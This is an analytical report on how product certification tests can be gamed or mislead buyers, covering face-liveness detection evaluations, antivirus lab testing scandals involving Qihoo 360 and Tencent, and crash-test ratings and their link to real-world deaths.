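RIVR tested 12 passive and six active systems with 645 volunteers and the same three phone models, according to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors. DHS set a threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure. The BPCER threshold was 5 per cent, more lenient than RIVTD's 3 per cent. The counts below come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, except the last row, which comes from Paravision's announcement.

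| | Passive (of 12) | Active (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER threshold | 8 | 2 |
| Met the APCER threshold | 1 | 3 |
| Met every threshold | 1 | 1 |

Only two systems met every threshold, a passive one from Paravision and an active one from Idemia Public Security. Paravision's had an APCER of 1.7 per cent and a BPCER of about 0.5 per cent, and Idemia's had an APCER of 3.3 per cent and a BPCER of 4.8 per cent. An active system from Identy.io had the lowest APCER, zero, but missed the BPCER threshold because it rejected 6 per cent of genuine users.

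Paravision reported that the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times its own rate of 1.7 per cent. Allowing for rounding, that is between about 12 and 15 per cent. The ten remaining passive systems did no better.

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because RIVR reports the worst case. According to Incode, whose system was the runner-up, the published APCER covers only the most successful subtype of attack within the most successful class. A system that stopped every attack of three subtypes but let through 13 per cent of a fourth would score 13 per cent. Incode rightly tells buyers to check the results for each subtype too, but the worst-case figure is still a sensible headline result, for the same reason that the ISO standard recommends judging a detector by its worst species.

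RIVR also offers evidence that a system can stop expensive attacks and still miss cheaper ones. The vendor Aware entered one passive and one active system. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company reports that its passive system blocked all class C attacks. That system still missed the APCER threshold, so cheaper attacks from class A or B must have beaten it. Aware's active system blocked everything in classes A and B, but it must have let through too many class C attacks, because it did well enough on the other measures and only Idemia's active system met every threshold. A buyer who knew only that a product had passed a test with hyper-realistic masks could not safely assume that it would stop a photograph.

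### Did certified products fail?

Aware, Idemia, Identy.io, Incode and Paravision have identified themselves as RIVR entrants. iBeta's list includes a Level 2 letter for each of them from before RIVR's results came out, with dates ranging from 2019 to October 2025. Aware also announced a pass at all three levels from another laboratory weeks before the results, according to Biometric Update's *Aware passes Level 3 biometric liveness evaluation by BixeLab*.

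These dates do not prove that a certified product failed. A letter covers one version of one product, and none of the five companies has said which version it entered in RIVR. For example, Aware's Level 2 letter from iBeta covers software from 2020. Even the same version could legitimately have received both results, because RIVR's BPCER threshold is much stricter than iBeta's, and a vendor might choose a looser setting for RIVR that lets more attacks through.

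Incode's record shows how hard it is to compare results from different tests. In iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023), testers got past a product called Omni once in 1,500 attacks. Incode's passive entry in RIVR, whichever product it was, let through more than one in ten attacks of the subtype it handled worst. Then in February 2026, iBeta reported no successes in 900 attacks in a Level 3 test of a product called Deepsight. Incode presents the last two results as a sign of rapid improvement, which may be right. But the Level 3 test used only three attack species, and Incode has not said which attack beat its RIVR entry, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the later test included it.

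Identy.io's results at iBeta and in RIVR differ in how often its software rejected genuine users. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) reports that the software stopped every attack in both tests. It rejected no genuine users in iBeta's smaller test, but in RIVR it rejected 3.4 per cent on Android and about 6 per cent on iPhones. These errors matter to anyone who has to run a call centre for locked-out customers.

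Paravision made no errors of either kind at iBeta's Level 2. In *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*, it argues that a test on which many products get perfect scores is useful as a minimum but cannot help a buyer choose between them. It compares iBeta's letters to the safety mark on a stereo, which doesn't indicate sound quality. Paravision had the best results among passive systems in RIVR and has an obvious interest in promoting it, but the point holds for any pass/fail test. The article also defends iBeta against the charge of a conflict of interest on the ground that someone has to pay for testing, though for RIVR the government paid.

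### Aliases

DHS publishes the results under aliases such as PAD-P9. Before the first demonstration, Federal News Network reported that the department had promised to keep individual companies' performance anonymous. A company may reveal its own alias, and those with good results tend to do so. After RIVTD, for example, Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* identified ID R&D as the owner of a passive system that had caught every attack. After RIVR, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its "full compliance". In these announcements, no company claims the RIVTD system that let through 88 per cent of printed and on-screen photographs.

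Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* counted only three companies that had disclosed their liveness results. Aware and Incode also disclosed theirs, and the five companies account for seven of the 18 entries. Some of the announcements are selective. Incode's headline places it "among top performers", but its page explains at length how DHS calculates APCER without giving the figure for Incode's passive system.

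A vendor's silence about its score is only weak evidence that it did badly. It would be conclusive if every vendor took part and every good one announced its score. But most vendors did not take part, and the list of entrants is secret, so a buyer cannot tell a vendor that did badly from one that never entered. Suppose that 100 companies sell liveness software, a third of them have a good product, and 18 enter the test. The six good entrants announce their results and the 12 others keep quiet. Of the 94 silent companies, about 27 have a good product but never entered. A buyer who meets a silent company should lower the estimated chance that its product is good only from 33 to 29 per cent.

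Paravision advises buyers to ask each vendor whether it entered the test and under which alias. Asking is easy and would help, because buyers learn more from a vendor's refusal to answer than from the silence of a vendor nobody has asked. A large customer, such as a bank or a government agency, could make the answer a condition of the contract.

Without aliases, companies might stay away, and DHS would learn less about the market. Its findings on identity documents led to a recommendation that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10 per cent, which NIST has since adopted in its guidelines. Yet 45 developers took part in NIST's own test, even though it named all of them, including those that did badly. The comparison is imperfect because NIST's test was less risky for developers, who submitted prototypes and did not have to send staff or prepare an app for volunteers. But it does show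 that developers will sometimes take part without anonymity.

### Injection attacks

All the results so far concern fake objects in front of a camera. Injection attacks, which bypass the camera, fall outside both ISO/IEC 30107-3 and NIST's 2023 test. A detector could therefore have a true APCER of zero and still offer no protection against injection.

The current edition of the ISO standard appeared in January 2023. That September, Ngan and colleagues at NIST described injection as a recent and particular concern on personal devices, where the organisation checking the selfie cannot be sure that the picture came from the phone's camera. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for testing defences against injection, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and ISO and IEC have taken up the subject as ISO/IEC 25456. BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* refers to a report dated 27 October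 2025 on an injection test of FaceTec's software, and iBeta launched its own test in 2026. A bank that took NIST's warning seriously in 2023 therefore had to wait about a year for a common specification and more than two years for a test from iBeta, the best-known liveness laboratory.

During that time, banks could keep collecting liveness letters that were accurate and current but did not cover injection attacks. Buyers had to know what the ISO standard left out, and they had little reason to check when they saw "0 per cent" beside the name of an international standard.

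It is much harder to establish how much fraud involves injection. Neither NIST nor SAIC gives a count of cases, though SAIC lists injection among the threats to public trust in these systems. Identy.io calls it "the fast-growing threat today" but gives no figures, and the same announcement advertises the company's protection against it. Growth rates from vendors would need caution anyway, because a vendor can count only the attempts its software catches. Its total omits successful attacks that nobody notices, and rises when the vendor signs up more customers or improves its detector, even if criminals have changed nothing.

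Even without those figures, there is a case for testing injection separately. A mask takes money and hours of work, and someone has to hold it up to a camera for each attempt. Digital material is easier to reuse, so an attacker may be able to make many more attempts with the same money and effort. An attack that works once in 1,000 independent attempts has about an 86 per cent chance of going unnoticed in a test of 150, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting in.

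## Antivirus certification

The laboratories that test antivirus software have faced adaptive attackers for decades, because malware authors can alter a malicious program slightly and send it out again with almost no effort. The laboratories have also caught vendors adapting to the tests. The three best-known laboratories are AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, and vendors advertise the awards they win there.

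### From shared lists to live attacks

Early tests often went wrong because nobody had checked the samples. A former antivirus developer, commenting as "drsolly" on Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, recalled a test from around 1990 that counted a file as a virus if any product flagged it, so the product with the most false alarms won.

The WildList, which began in 1993, gave testers a better collection. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a cooperative list of malware found on real computers and validated by security professionals. To win Virus Bulletin's VB100 award, a product had to detect everything on the list without raising a false alarm on a set of clean files.

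The list was a fixed suite that vendors could prepare for. It came out monthly, and for its *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* (2015) Virus Bulletin used a version released a week before the test deadline. Many products did very well, and Hawes (2015), in *VB100 comparative review on Windows 8.1 Pro 64-bit*, mentions "perfect or near-perfect fields" in a few recent rounds. Virus Bulletin also tested the products on samples its laboratory had first seen within the previous two weeks.

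Other tests also gave vendors extra time to prepare. For a file-detection test in March 2013, AV-Comparatives stopped adding malware to its collection on 22 February but let the 20 products update until 28 February, so vendors had six more days to deal with malware already in circulation.

An antivirus product can score almost perfectly on known samples and still detect new ones poorly. Antivirus software identifies a known file by its *signature*, a stored pattern, and uses general rules about suspicious code or behaviour to catch files that have no stored signature. Suppose product A has signatures for 99 per cent of the samples in a test and its rules catch 40 per cent of the rest, giving it a score of 99.4 per cent. Product B has signatures for only 90 per cent, but its rules catch 80 per cent of the rest, so it scores 98 per cent. But on new malware, for which neither product has a signature,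 B catches 80 per cent and A only 40 per cent.

A *retrospective test* measures this second ability directly. The laboratory stops the product from updating after a set date, then tests it on malware that first appeared later. But the frozen product also lacks the updates its users would receive. If A's vendor issues new signatures within an hour and B's vendor takes a week, A's customers may still be safer.

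In a *live test*, products can update and go online while the laboratory exposes them to current threats, for example by visiting an infected web page. AV-Comparatives explained in *Whole Product Dynamic “Real-World” Protection Test* (2015) that it used live testing because malware increasingly reached people through the internet and because products had gained defences, such as blocking dangerous web addresses, that a scan of stored files does not test.

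Live tests use fewer samples than file-detection tests because each case takes longer. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test March-June 2013* (2013) had 1,972 cases over four months, while the file-detection test that March had 136,610 samples. If cases are independent, a score of 98 per cent on 1,972 of them has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so small differences between products mean little. A second laboratory also cannot repeat the test later, because the infected pages will have changed or disappeared.

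### Splitting the data by date

Researchers who build malware detectors with machine learning face the same problem with known and new samples. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this problem had inflated published results. It tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MAMADROID, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware.

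Their measure was the F₁ score, which combines *precision* (P), the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with *recall* (R), the share of the malware that the detector flags:

F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. Researchers usually shuffle all their samples, divide them into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this method with two ways of splitting the apps by date.

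| How the apps were split | DREBIN | MAMADROID |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use, since nobody can train a detector on malware that does not exist yet. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family can often recognise the others. Shuffling puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data, whereas in real use some families are entirely new.

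If the harmless apps in a collection come from a different period than the malware, a detector may also learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from harmless apps. It could do so by checking for functions that Android did not offer when the malware was written. The liveness software that seemed to detect the edge of the photograph had a similar flaw.

The share of malware in the test set also affects the score. MAMADROID had reported an F₁ of up to 0.99 on a test set that was 86 per cent malware. A program that flagged every app would score 0.92 on that set. With 10 per cent malware, which is closer to the share among real Android apps, the same program would score 0.18.

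The drop in the table probably overstates the problem for commercial products. The researchers trained each detector once and tested it on up to two years of new apps, while antivirus vendors update theirs constantly. In a longer version of the study with 259,230 apps from five years, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found that detectors need regular retraining to stay stable, but that ageing was less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files. However, both studies left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, and these ambiguous cases are probably the hardest to classify.

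A laboratory that wants its score to predict protection against new malware has to record when each sample first appeared and when the product last updated. Without those dates, a buyer cannot tell whether a score of 99 per cent comes from recognising known samples or from rules that can also detect new ones.

### Qihoo 360 and Tencent

Fresh samples do not help if the laboratory tests a different product from the one people use. On 30 April 2015 the three laboratories published a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, about the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360. Qihoo's software contained four detection engines, including one licensed from Bitdefender and its own engine, QVM. In every product Qihoo submitted for testing, the Bitdefender engine was on by default and QVM was off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the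 versions generally available to users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings.

Users could change the settings, but most people never do, so most tests use the defaults. The laboratories wrote that, according to all their test data, the users' version would give "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false alarms. They revoked all the certifications and rankings Qihoo had earned that year.

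When the laboratories asked for an explanation, Qihoo first confirmed smaller adjustments. It had switched on detection of cracked software and licence-key generators, and directed the product's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. It took several more requests for Qihoo to confirm that the engine settings differed too.

Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it had turned off the outside engine in the public version because most of its users had less powerful computers. Qihoo also wrote that nobody had claimed the public version protected people less well than the tested one, but the joint statement had said it did.

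What the laboratories knew is harder to establish. Testers sometimes agreed with vendors to depart from default settings. In its March 2013 test, AV-Comparatives set a few products to their highest settings, or left them lower, as their vendors wished. But Qihoo's test versions arrived with the Bitdefender engine already on, so a tester who left the settings alone would have had no reason to notice.

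Qihoo then left the tests. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company called the laboratories' standards outdated and argued that they reflected the habits of Western internet users. Qihoo may have had a point about Chinese users, but the version it gave them was different from the one it submitted for testing.

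Qihoo had also accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The laboratories found markers naming test laboratories in both companies' products and in Qihoo's own. The markers suggested that the software might behave differently depending on where it was running. However, the laboratories found no evidence of any significant advantage and accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations.

Within a week they censured Tencent for a different offence, cheating in speed tests. Besides protection, AV-TEST measures how much an antivirus product slows a computer down. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*) that Tencent's speed had improved suspiciously from one month to the next. AV-TEST found that the product did not scan programs on a certain list, which it recognised by file name. The list included every program in the speed test, some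 of them not widely used, and it grew each month to include the programs in the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's performance fell sharply.

The shortcut could also have let an attacker get a virus past the scanner by giving it the right file name, as John Hawes of Virus Bulletin pointed out in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015). Hawes suggested that Tencent could have kept up with changes in the test because its software constantly sent data from users' computers back to the company. "It's very difficult to keep anything secret," he said. If a product can send data back to its maker, a withheld test stays secret only until the product is first run on it. Hidden prompts in AI tests carry the same risk.

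Tencent threatened to sue AV-TEST. In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He, 2015), Wu Bo, a manager in Tencent's security products department, said that Tencent, unlike Qihoo, had submitted exactly the product it offered to users. Virus Bulletin's statement that the shortcuts were in "all recent public versions" supports this claim. Wu also argued that a large gain in speed was worth a minimal loss of security. This might justify skipping some common programs, but it does not explain why the list followed AV-TEST's choices.

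The Register reported that all three laboratories stripped Tencent of its 2015 awards, but Wu said that AV-Comparatives had promised not to cancel any. Virus Bulletin announced that the laboratories would revoke "all affected" awards, so both accounts could be close to the truth if the shortcuts had not affected AV-Comparatives' tests.

Catching Qihoo required testing the version that ordinary customers received, just as some car testers buy from dealers. Downloading a copy from the vendor's website was not enough, because Qihoo had put its test versions on parts of its sites that appeared to be public. Testing the public version would not have caught Tencent unless the tester also varied the test. Drsolly argued that the laboratories should have been giving files random names all along, which would have added a few seconds to each test. Random names would have defeated Tencent's list, though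 a vendor could write one that recognises programs by their contents instead.

CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) reports that the laboratories promised stricter controls on vendors after the Tencent case. In a forum thread started by FleischmannTV (2015), a tester with the username IBK wrote that nearly all testers already accepted only products available on vendors' websites, but that vendors could still find ways to cheat. Sample lists have also become more current. In 2013 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry forum, set up a Real Time Threat List so that testers no longer had to wait for the monthly WildList.

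### What users actually meet

Even an honest live test leaves out the user, who may ignore a warning or install something harmful. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) included real users by borrowing a method from medicine. The researchers gave 50 people in Montreal identical laptops with Trend Micro antivirus software and followed them for four months. Participants bought the laptops at a discount, so that they would treat them as their own, and got the money back if they attended every monthly check. At each check, the researchers searched the laptop for malware that the software had missed.

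The antivirus software detected 95 separate threats on 19 laptops, so 38 per cent of users would have been exposed without it. The researchers found 18 threats on ten laptops (20 per cent) that the software had missed. Most of these were adware, which shows unwanted advertisements, or other unwanted programs such as browser toolbars. One was a fake antivirus program that blocked the user's applications and prompted the user for payment details.

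In their fuller account of 2018, the researchers reclassified the suspicious files and counted 20 missed threats. Trend Micro's product had stopped 95 of 115 threats, or 83 per cent. If they counted only adware and the fake antivirus program as misses, the figure rose to 92 per cent. Two commercial laboratories had given the product 98 and 99 per cent for the same period.

The researchers concluded that the product did worse in real use than in the laboratory, but the gap depends heavily on what counts as malware. AV-Comparatives removed adware from its collection for a test in September 2013. If the field study had also excluded adware from the misses, the only miss would have been the fake antivirus program, and the product would have stopped 95 of 96 threats, or 99 per cent. A few of the 95 detections were adware too, but removing them would hardly change the result. However, the researchers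 could count only the infections that their own tools or the users noticed, so well-hidden malware would have made the product look better than it was.

The study was also small, and one user accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. Trend Micro paid for part of the research. The 2013 paper names a Trend Micro product for home users and the 2018 paper names a business product, so it is unclear whether the laboratories tested the same software as the study. The study is better evidence that antivirus software misses things users would want it to stop than that laboratories exaggerate its performance against serious malware.

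Microsoft made a different complaint about laboratory tests in January 2013, after its products had failed to win certification from AV-TEST. It argued that testers should give more weight to malware that many customers encounter. Its products had missed 9 per cent of a set of 216,000 recent samples, but 94 per cent of the missed samples had never reached any of its customers, according to a statement quoted by DVHardware. That leaves fewer than 1,200 missed samples that had reached a customer. SiliconANGLE (2013) reported that Joe Blackbird of Microsoft put the share of customers affected by malware missed in the test at 0.0033 per cent.

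AV-Comparatives then tried out the idea in a *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test* (2014), which Microsoft commissioned. It reanalysed a test of 129,253 samples using Microsoft's data on how many computers had met each one. These are some of the results:

| Product | Samples missed | Customer impact (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| F-Secure | 0.3% | 2.0 |
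| Microsoft | 9.9% | 3.6 |
| Emsisoft | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| AhnLab | 9.5% | 30.6 |

Microsoft missed about 20 times as many samples as Emsisoft, but its misses had almost the same impact on customers. AhnLab missed slightly fewer samples than Microsoft, but its misses had more than eight times the impact. A detection rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the missed samples affect customers.

The formula exaggerates the effect, however. For each malware family *f*, let *m* be the number of computers that met the files a product missed, *n* the number that met any of the test files, and *w* the family's share of all the computers that met serious malware. The score is:

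impact = Σ *w*ₓ*m*ₓ ÷ Σ *w*ₓ*n*ₓ, where the sums run over every family *x*

Both *w* and the computer counts rise with how common a family is, so the score weights common families twice. Suppose one family reached 1,000 computers and has a weight of 0.1, while another reached 100 and has a weight of 0.01. A product that missed only the second family failed on 100 of 1,100 encounters, or 9 per cent, but its score is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. The scores are useful for ranking products by their failures on common malware, but they are not literally the number of computers affected, despite AV-Comparatives' description.

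Microsoft's data also favoured Microsoft. When Microsoft had no figures for a file it had missed, it assumed the file was rare and used the average for rare files. AV-Comparatives called the analysis a prototype and invited other vendors to contribute data. It has also pointed out that vendors who dismiss missed samples as rare or harmless often add detection for them later.

Weighting by past encounters works well for an ordinary user whose main worry is widespread malware. It works much less well for a company under targeted attack, because a file written for one victim gets almost no weight. Attackers can also spread a rare file more widely once they learn that it gets past a popular product.

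### Who controls the test

Vendors can object to a test, try to stop its publication or refuse to take part. In February 2017 the security vendor CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs, an American testing company, from publishing results for CrowdStrike's product Falcon. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had obtained the software improperly and had not tested it fully. The court refused, and NSS published a poor rating.

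In 2018 AMTSO adopted a testing standard under which testers publish a plan, notify vendors and give them a chance to comment. That September, NSS sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under antitrust law, alleging that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow the standard. NSS and CrowdStrike settled in 2019. NSS withdrew the 2017 results and acknowledged that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly switched on Falcon's prevention features. NSS closed in 2020.

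No court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS's retraction supports one argument for the AMTSO standard, that a vendor who sees the plan can point out a faulty set-up before the results come out. But advance notice also helps a vendor prepare a special version for the test. A tester can tell vendors how it will configure their products but limit that risk by keeping the samples secret and obtaining the software independently.

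Vendors have more power when a test is voluntary. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which have tested security products for businesses since 2019. Thirty vendors took part in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Three of the largest withdrew before the 2025 round. Microsoft announced its decision in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed theirs on 12 September, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*.

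All three gave similar reasons. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025) says that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on new products and on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. SentinelOne said it was prioritising product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources. All three also praised MITRE or its evaluations.

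These explanations are plausible, because the evaluations take a lot of work. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also attributes the absences to vendors' product priorities and market conditions. But vendors also had less to gain by then. Palo Alto Networks had reported detecting 100 per cent of attack techniques in the previous two rounds, so another round could at best have repeated that result. Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, had already warned buyers not to trust such claims. SecurityWeek quoted her as saying that a vendor claiming 100 per cent was probably showing only favourable parts of the results, using settings no real customer would use, or treating the evaluation as a contest.

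Microsoft also questioned antivirus tests when it did well in them. In 2020, while announcing perfect scores from AV-TEST for speed and usability, it wrote that such tests did not necessarily reflect real attacks but could influence important business decisions. Its absence in 2025 still left buyers with less information. A company choosing between Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which took part that year, could read new results only for CrowdStrike.

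## Crash tests and vehicle emissions tests

Crash testing is the strongest case for a fixed set of tests, because a concrete barrier does not adapt to the test. Engineers find out how people die in crashes and reproduce those crashes in a laboratory. Manufacturers do adapt, but if the test resembles real crashes closely enough, a car designed to pass is also safer on the road. Researchers can check whether this happens because the US government records every fatal crash on public roads, while nobody has a similar record of the masks that fool liveness checks or the malware that antivirus software misses.

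### Who tests cars, and who pays

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, has rated cars since 1995. Insurers and their associations provide all its funding, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. The insurers number more than 100 and together write 94 per cent of US premiums for private car liability insurance, according to IIHS's *Membership*. The institute therefore does not depend on car-makers' fees, and insurers have little reason to want lenient ratings because they pay when people are hurt.

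According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the institute buys cars for crash tests at its own facility from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. A maker that asks for a test outside the regular schedule reimburses the institute for the car. IIHS rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In the frontal tests, engineers measure how far the crash pushed the structure into the cabin, read the sensors in the dummies, and judge how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummies' movement. Technicians put greasepaint on each dummy's head to show what it hits. A near miss can also count against the car, because a real person might be taller than the dummy.

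Buyers cannot use the frontal grades to compare a small car with a large one. Each car hits the barrier with its own weight, so a heavier car has a more severe crash. In the side test, a moving barrier of fixed weight hits the car, so buyers can compare those grades across sizes.

IIHS bases some crash-test ratings on the maker's own tests. Its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) allows established makers to submit video and data for several categories. A maker with no record at IIHS can do so only for one passenger-side frontal test, and only after the car has earned a good grade in IIHS's own driver-side test. IIHS does not accept makers' data for its newest rear-seat test. Using makers' data lets IIHS rate more cars sooner, but for those ratings it loses the protection of choosing which car is tested.

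IIHS ratings are separate from the legal requirements for selling a car in the United States. Under federal law (*49 USC 30115*), manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and fix a label to each vehicle. They may not do so if, exercising reasonable care, they have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. This certification is only a declaration by the manufacturer. The standards set a minimum level of performance, according to a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020).

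NHTSA tests cars after they go on sale instead of approving them beforehand. Each year it buys a sample of cars from dealers and sends them to contract laboratories, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. The agency publishes step-by-step test procedures but warns that they may be less severe than the standards and may change without notice. A maker that runs only the published tests cannot be sure its cars comply.

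Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers support Euro NCAP, which awards European cars up to five stars. Each member pays for at least one test a year. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* notes that manufacturers often ask for tests of their own models. Whoever sponsors a test pays for it and normally chooses the laboratory, so a manufacturer can choose the lab that tests its own car.

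Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, limits how a manufacturer can use that choice. No make of car may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row. Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars, which must be selected at random from normal production and have the latest software. It publishes the software version on its website, which helps guard against special test builds like Qihoo 360's. If inspectors find prototype parts in a test car, Euro NCAP repeats the test and withholds the star rating until the new result is in. It also obtains the maker's next two models by stricter means, such as taking them from dealers' stock, and waits until customers have had those models for at least a month.

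Euro NCAP tests only one variant of each model, normally the best-selling one, even if another might do worse. Separate rules extend the star rating to other variants.

### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared 72 groups of cars from model years 1997 to 2009, all with standard side airbags for the head and torso. They included only these cars because airbags were already known to save lives, and they wanted to know whether the rating predicted death risk beyond the effect of having airbags.

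The researchers counted the drivers who died in left-side impacts from 2000 to 2009, then divided by the estimated number of drivers in police-reported left-side crashes. Counting deaths per crash, instead of per car on the road, keeps a car from looking more protective just because it crashes less often. They also recalculated each crash-test grade without the rear dummy's results, since they were studying drivers.

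To allow for other differences, they used logistic regression. If *p* is the chance that a driver dies in such a crash, the model is

log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*(grade) + *c*(driver's age and sex, vehicle type and weight)

where *b* measures the effect of a grade compared with poor. For a good grade, *b* corresponded to odds of death 0.30 times as high. Deaths are rare even in these crashes, so that means a risk about 70 per cent lower.

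| Driver-only grade | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Adjusted reduction compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 92 | 70% |
| Acceptable | 136 | 64% |
| Marginal | 190 | 49% |
| Poor | 347 | – |

The researchers also put the parts of the grade into one model as separate variables, and only the grade for the car's structure significantly predicted deaths. Makers had therefore built sides that resisted crushing, rather than just tuning their cars to produce good readings from a dummy.

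Teoh and Lund worked for IIHS, which funded the study, but a stronger reason for caution is that people who drive less carefully may choose poor-rated cars and have worse crashes. Adjusting for age and sex would only partly correct for this. Deaths per registered car were 68 per cent lower in good-rated cars in impacts on the occupant's own side, but also 65 per cent lower in rear crashes and 57 per cent lower in frontal ones. Teoh and Lund attribute this to stronger cabins, which help in many kinds of crash. Newer cars or more careful owners could produce the same pattern, and the model did not adjust for a car's age. The 70 per cent figure may well be too high, though differences in drivers and car age alone would not easily explain the steady improvement from grade to grade.

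The grade IIHS published, which included the rear dummy, ranked drivers' risk slightly less well. Drivers of cars graded marginal died in 126 of every 100,000 left-side crashes, against 135 for cars graded acceptable, which is the better grade. A grade that combines two seats can mislead someone who cares about only one.

Grades also discard information. Mueller, an IIHS engineer, describes a 2019 analysis by Teoh and Arbelaez that used the underlying crash measurements. Lower readings were associated with a lower risk of death, so improvements mattered even when they did not move a car into a higher grade. This is direct evidence for publishing scores as well as whether a product passed.

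The effect was much smaller for the newer *small overlap* test, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) used a similar method and also adjusted for the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11 per cent for acceptable cars and a statistically insignificant 5 per cent for marginal ones.

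The 12 per cent reduction covers all frontal crashes, because federal databases do not identify small overlap crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) cites an earlier finding that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good grades in the older frontal test. If small overlap crashes also account for a quarter of deaths, and the rating makes no difference in other frontal crashes, a 12 per cent reduction overall would mean about 48 per cent in small overlap crashes. The true figure is probably lower, since a stronger cabin should help in other frontal crashes too.

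IIHS (2026) estimated that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. This method credits the tests with the whole improvement, but Teoh and Lund acknowledge that federal rules and a commitment by car-makers also helped to spread side airbags. Insurers gave IIHS $600 million over those years, and saving even a tenth of the estimated number of lives would be a large return on that money.

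### Protecting the side that gets tested

IIHS introduced the small overlap test on the driver's side in 2012. The structures that absorb a frontal crash are mostly in the middle half of the car's front. When only the outer quarter hits a tree or a pole, the force bypasses these structures and goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. At first only about 10 per cent of the cars tested earned a good grade. Manufacturers strengthened cabins, extended bumpers and lengthened side curtain airbags, and by 2016 they had changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good grade.

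IIHS engineers next wondered about the passenger. They took seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side, and crashed the passenger's side in the same way. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good grade. These are the results in IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016):

| Model | Passenger-side grade | What differed from the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion into the cabin |
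| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Similar structure, but the dummy's head slid between the front airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

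When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably strengthened only the driver's side in a way an inspector could not see, by using a stronger material or metal a few millimetres thicker.

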